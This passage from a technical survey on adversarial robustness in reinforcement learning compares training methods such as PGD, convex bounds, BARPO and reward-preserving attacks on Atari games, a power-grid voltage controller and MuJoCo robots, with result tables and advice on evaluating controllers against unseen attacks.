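| Game | Attack on half of the training frames | Penalty, PGD | Penalty, convex bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 10.1; −21.0 | 21.0; 21.0 | 21.0; 21.0 |
| Freeway | 25.4; 0.0 | 33.9; 23.7 | 30.0; 30.0 |
| Bank Heist | 1,126; 9 | 1,245; 1,006 | 1,235; 1,232 |
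| RoadRunner | 22,944; 14 | 34,032; 20,402 | 44,638; 44,732 |

Increasing the attack to 50 steps did not noticeably lower the scores of the controllers trained with the convex bound. Zhang and colleagues also proved that these controllers would keep the same action under any allowed perturbation on all frames in Pong and Freeway, 98.4% of frames in Bank Heist and 47.5% in RoadRunner. They could not prove this for any frame with the PGD-trained controllers, even in Pong, where the PGD attack did no damage.

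### A voltage controller trained on attacked data

Training directly on attacked observations sometimes works. In March 2026, Chung and Zhang used it for a double DQN that controls voltages in a simulated power network with 123 nodes. Once an hour for 24 hours, the controller adjusts batteries, capacitors, voltage regulators and the inverters of 20 solar installations. It should keep voltages within 5% of nominal while limiting power losses and switching.

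The attacker could change only the voltage readings, by up to 0.1. If the controller receives voltages as fractions of the nominal value, a change of 0.1 makes a normal voltage appear 10% too high or too low. Both FGSM and PGD targeted the action with the lowest Q-value. PGD took 20 steps of 0.0125 from a random start.

Training lasted 9,000 episodes. The first 1,000 had no attacks because strong perturbations early on had made training unstable. After that, the program attacked with a probability of 0.5, replacing the next observation in the training record with a perturbed one, so the controller learned Q-values that accounted for the false readings.

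The rewards in the table are negative, so values closer to zero are better. The last two columns count voltages outside the 5% limit over 50 test episodes.

| Training | Clean reward | Reward under FGSM | Reward under PGD | Violations under FGSM | Violations under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −7.11 | −23.34 | −19.96 | 3,000 | 5,437 |
| With FGSM | −6.88 | −9.43 | −10.35 | 0 | 257 |
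| With PGD | −6.73 | −9.16 | −8.49 | 0 | 0 |

The controller trained with FGSM did not collapse under PGD, but it did worse than the one trained with PGD. Without an attack, both earned slightly higher rewards than the ordinary controller. Chung and Zhang suggest that attacks improved exploration by exposing the controller to more varied conditions. Alternatively, the ordinary controller may have been weak to begin with, since it had 650 violations without any attack, about one every two hours.

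The late start may explain why this training worked when Zhang and colleagues' version failed, but the tasks also differ. A walking robot's episode ends when it falls, while the power network's continues after a bad decision. The evidence for robustness is also narrower, because Chung and Zhang tested only FGSM and PGD, and both attacks used Q-values from the network being tested. If training distorted those values, the attacks might have targeted the wrong action.

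### The cost in clean performance

Training for robustness has made other controllers perform much worse. Adversarial training cut the success rate of Jin and colleagues' surgical controller from nine in 10 to three in 10 when it was not under attack. The provably robust version of Fischer and colleagues' student scored 5.1 in Pong, compared with 20.2 for an ordinary DQN, and 5,167 in RoadRunner, compared with 9,407.

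Li, Lv and colleagues (2025) examined where this cost comes from in *On the Tension between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*. They compared ordinary PPO with training that maximises the return under the strongest attacker it can find. The table shows each method's clean return and its lowest return across six attacks. The last column is for their own method, BARPO.

| Task | Ordinary training | Worst-case training | BARPO |
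|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081; 79 | 2,101; 1,001 | 3,684; 1,340 |
| Walker2d | 4,662; 336 | 2,095; 1,270 | 4,732; 2,699 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,048; −213 | 1,412; 1,079 | 4,837; 3,181 |
| Ant | 5,381; −3,107 | 1,709; 1,648 | 5,024; 2,825 |

Worst-case training greatly improved the worst return, but it reduced the clean return by between a third and almost three quarters.

Li and colleagues argue that this loss is a failure of optimisation, not a real conflict between the two goals. They assume that no allowed perturbation turns the observation into one that calls for a different best action. Under this assumption, the best controller without an attack is also the best one under attack. Gradient training may still fail to find it, because the strongest attacker sharply lowers the return of any fragile controller that training must pass through to reach a better one. Training then stops at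 a robust but mediocre solution. In a small example with two states and two actions, about a third of the starting points led to such a solution.

BARPO keeps the same budget but weakens the attacker during training. The attacker maximises the KL divergence between the clean and perturbed action distributions, as in the MAD attack, instead of minimising the return. BARPO also mixes in ordinary training. Even without it, BARPO's clean returns were 75% to 156% higher than those of worst-case training, and its worst returns were higher too. Much of the loss in return therefore came from the training method. This does not prove the explanation about fragile controllers, because a weaker attacker also does less damage to the data the controller collects.

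The assumption about best actions excludes cases where conflict is unavoidable. Suppose a cart must move left from position 0.05 and right from −0.05, and the attacker can shift the reading by 0.1, which is enough to make either position look like the other. A controller that moves strongly in the correct direction on clean readings will move strongly in the wrong direction under attack. One that moves weakly is safer but corrects its position more slowly. No training method can remove this trade-off unless the controller has another source of information, such as its earlier observations.

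### Attacks that leave the reward within reach

The budget can also be too large in some states and needlessly small in others. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, from January 2026, gives the example of a narrow bridge. If an attacker removes all useful information while the controller is crossing, no amount of training will get it across. In open ground, the controller could lose the same information and still recover. The paper therefore proposes adjusting the strength of the attack to the state. An attack preserves a fraction α of the reward if

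Q_attack ≥ Q_worst + α (Q_clean − Q_worst)

for every state and action. Each Q is the return of the best controller for that condition: under the chosen attack, under the worst allowed attack, and without an attack. If these are 100 without an attack and 20 under the worst one, then α = 0.6 requires that a well-adapted controller could still earn 68.

A higher α makes the controller less cautious. Roughly, training favours a safer action only if its gain in the worst case exceeds α/(1 − α) times its loss of clean return. The gain must exceed 1.5 times the loss at α = 0.6, but only about 0.43 times at α = 0.3. In a small grid world with dangerous cells, a controller planning for the worst attack did not take the path to the goal. A controller with α = 0.3 reached the goal while still taking the danger into account.

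The best neural-network controller for each attack cannot be computed, so the reward-preserving method estimates returns for a slowly updated copy of the current controller. Schott's group took a trained SAC controller for HalfCheetah and trained it for another 30 million steps against FGM_QAC, the critic attack described in the section on continuous actions. Controllers trained at a single perturbation size were robust mainly at that size. Drawing the size at random during training gave robustness over a wider range. Training with the reward-preserving method at α = 0.6 gave higher returns than training with random sizes, both at every tested strength and without an attack.

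These results support adapting the attack, but they come from one robot and three training runs per setting. The main comparison also used the same one-step attack for training and testing. Other attack methods produced the same pattern, but the paper leaves tests on changes to the environment's physics for later work. The evidence for BARPO is stronger because Li and colleagues tested it on four robots with attacks not used in training.

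### Retesting with unseen attacks

Controllers trained with the action-change penalty are best prepared for MAD, as explained in the section on continuous actions. Li and colleagues trained new PPO controllers with this penalty and tested them against a wider set of attacks.

| Task | No attack | MAD | Robust Sarsa | Learned attacker | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,518 | 3,045 | 1,407 | 1,476 | 1,286 |
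| Walker2d | 4,875 | 4,833 | 2,775 | 3,356 | 997 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,780 | 3,759 | 2,727 | 1,443 | 1,551 |
| Ant | 5,367 | 5,114 | 4,396 | 4,227 | 2,355 |

Every controller kept at least 78% of its return under MAD but less than 45% under PA-AD. On Walker2d, testing with MAD alone would have shown a loss of 1% instead of 80%. On HalfCheetah, the learned attacker did slightly more damage than PA-AD.

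The tester has to recompute all perturbations on the new weights, with a new critic for robust Sarsa and new networks for the learned attacks. This applies even to a controller that has trained in alternation with a learned attacker, since a new attacker may find a different weakness. Perturbations saved from the old controller are still useful for the transfer check in the previous section.

The test should also include perturbation budgets larger than the one used in training. Mądry and colleagues trained their MNIST classifier at ε = 0.3, and its accuracy fell sharply at budgets slightly above that value. A controller with a similar drop would have little protection if its sensor errors were slightly larger than expected.

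Reporting only the percentage of return lost can hide a poor controller. Li and colleagues' Ant controller with worst-case training lost less than 4% of its return under the strongest attack, but its clean return was 68% below that of ordinary training. A tester should therefore report the clean and attacked returns next to those of an ordinary controller. It also helps to choose κ, α and other training settings without using some of the attacks, and to run those attacks only once the settings are final. Otherwise, the tester may pick the settings that happen to do best against the attacks in the report.
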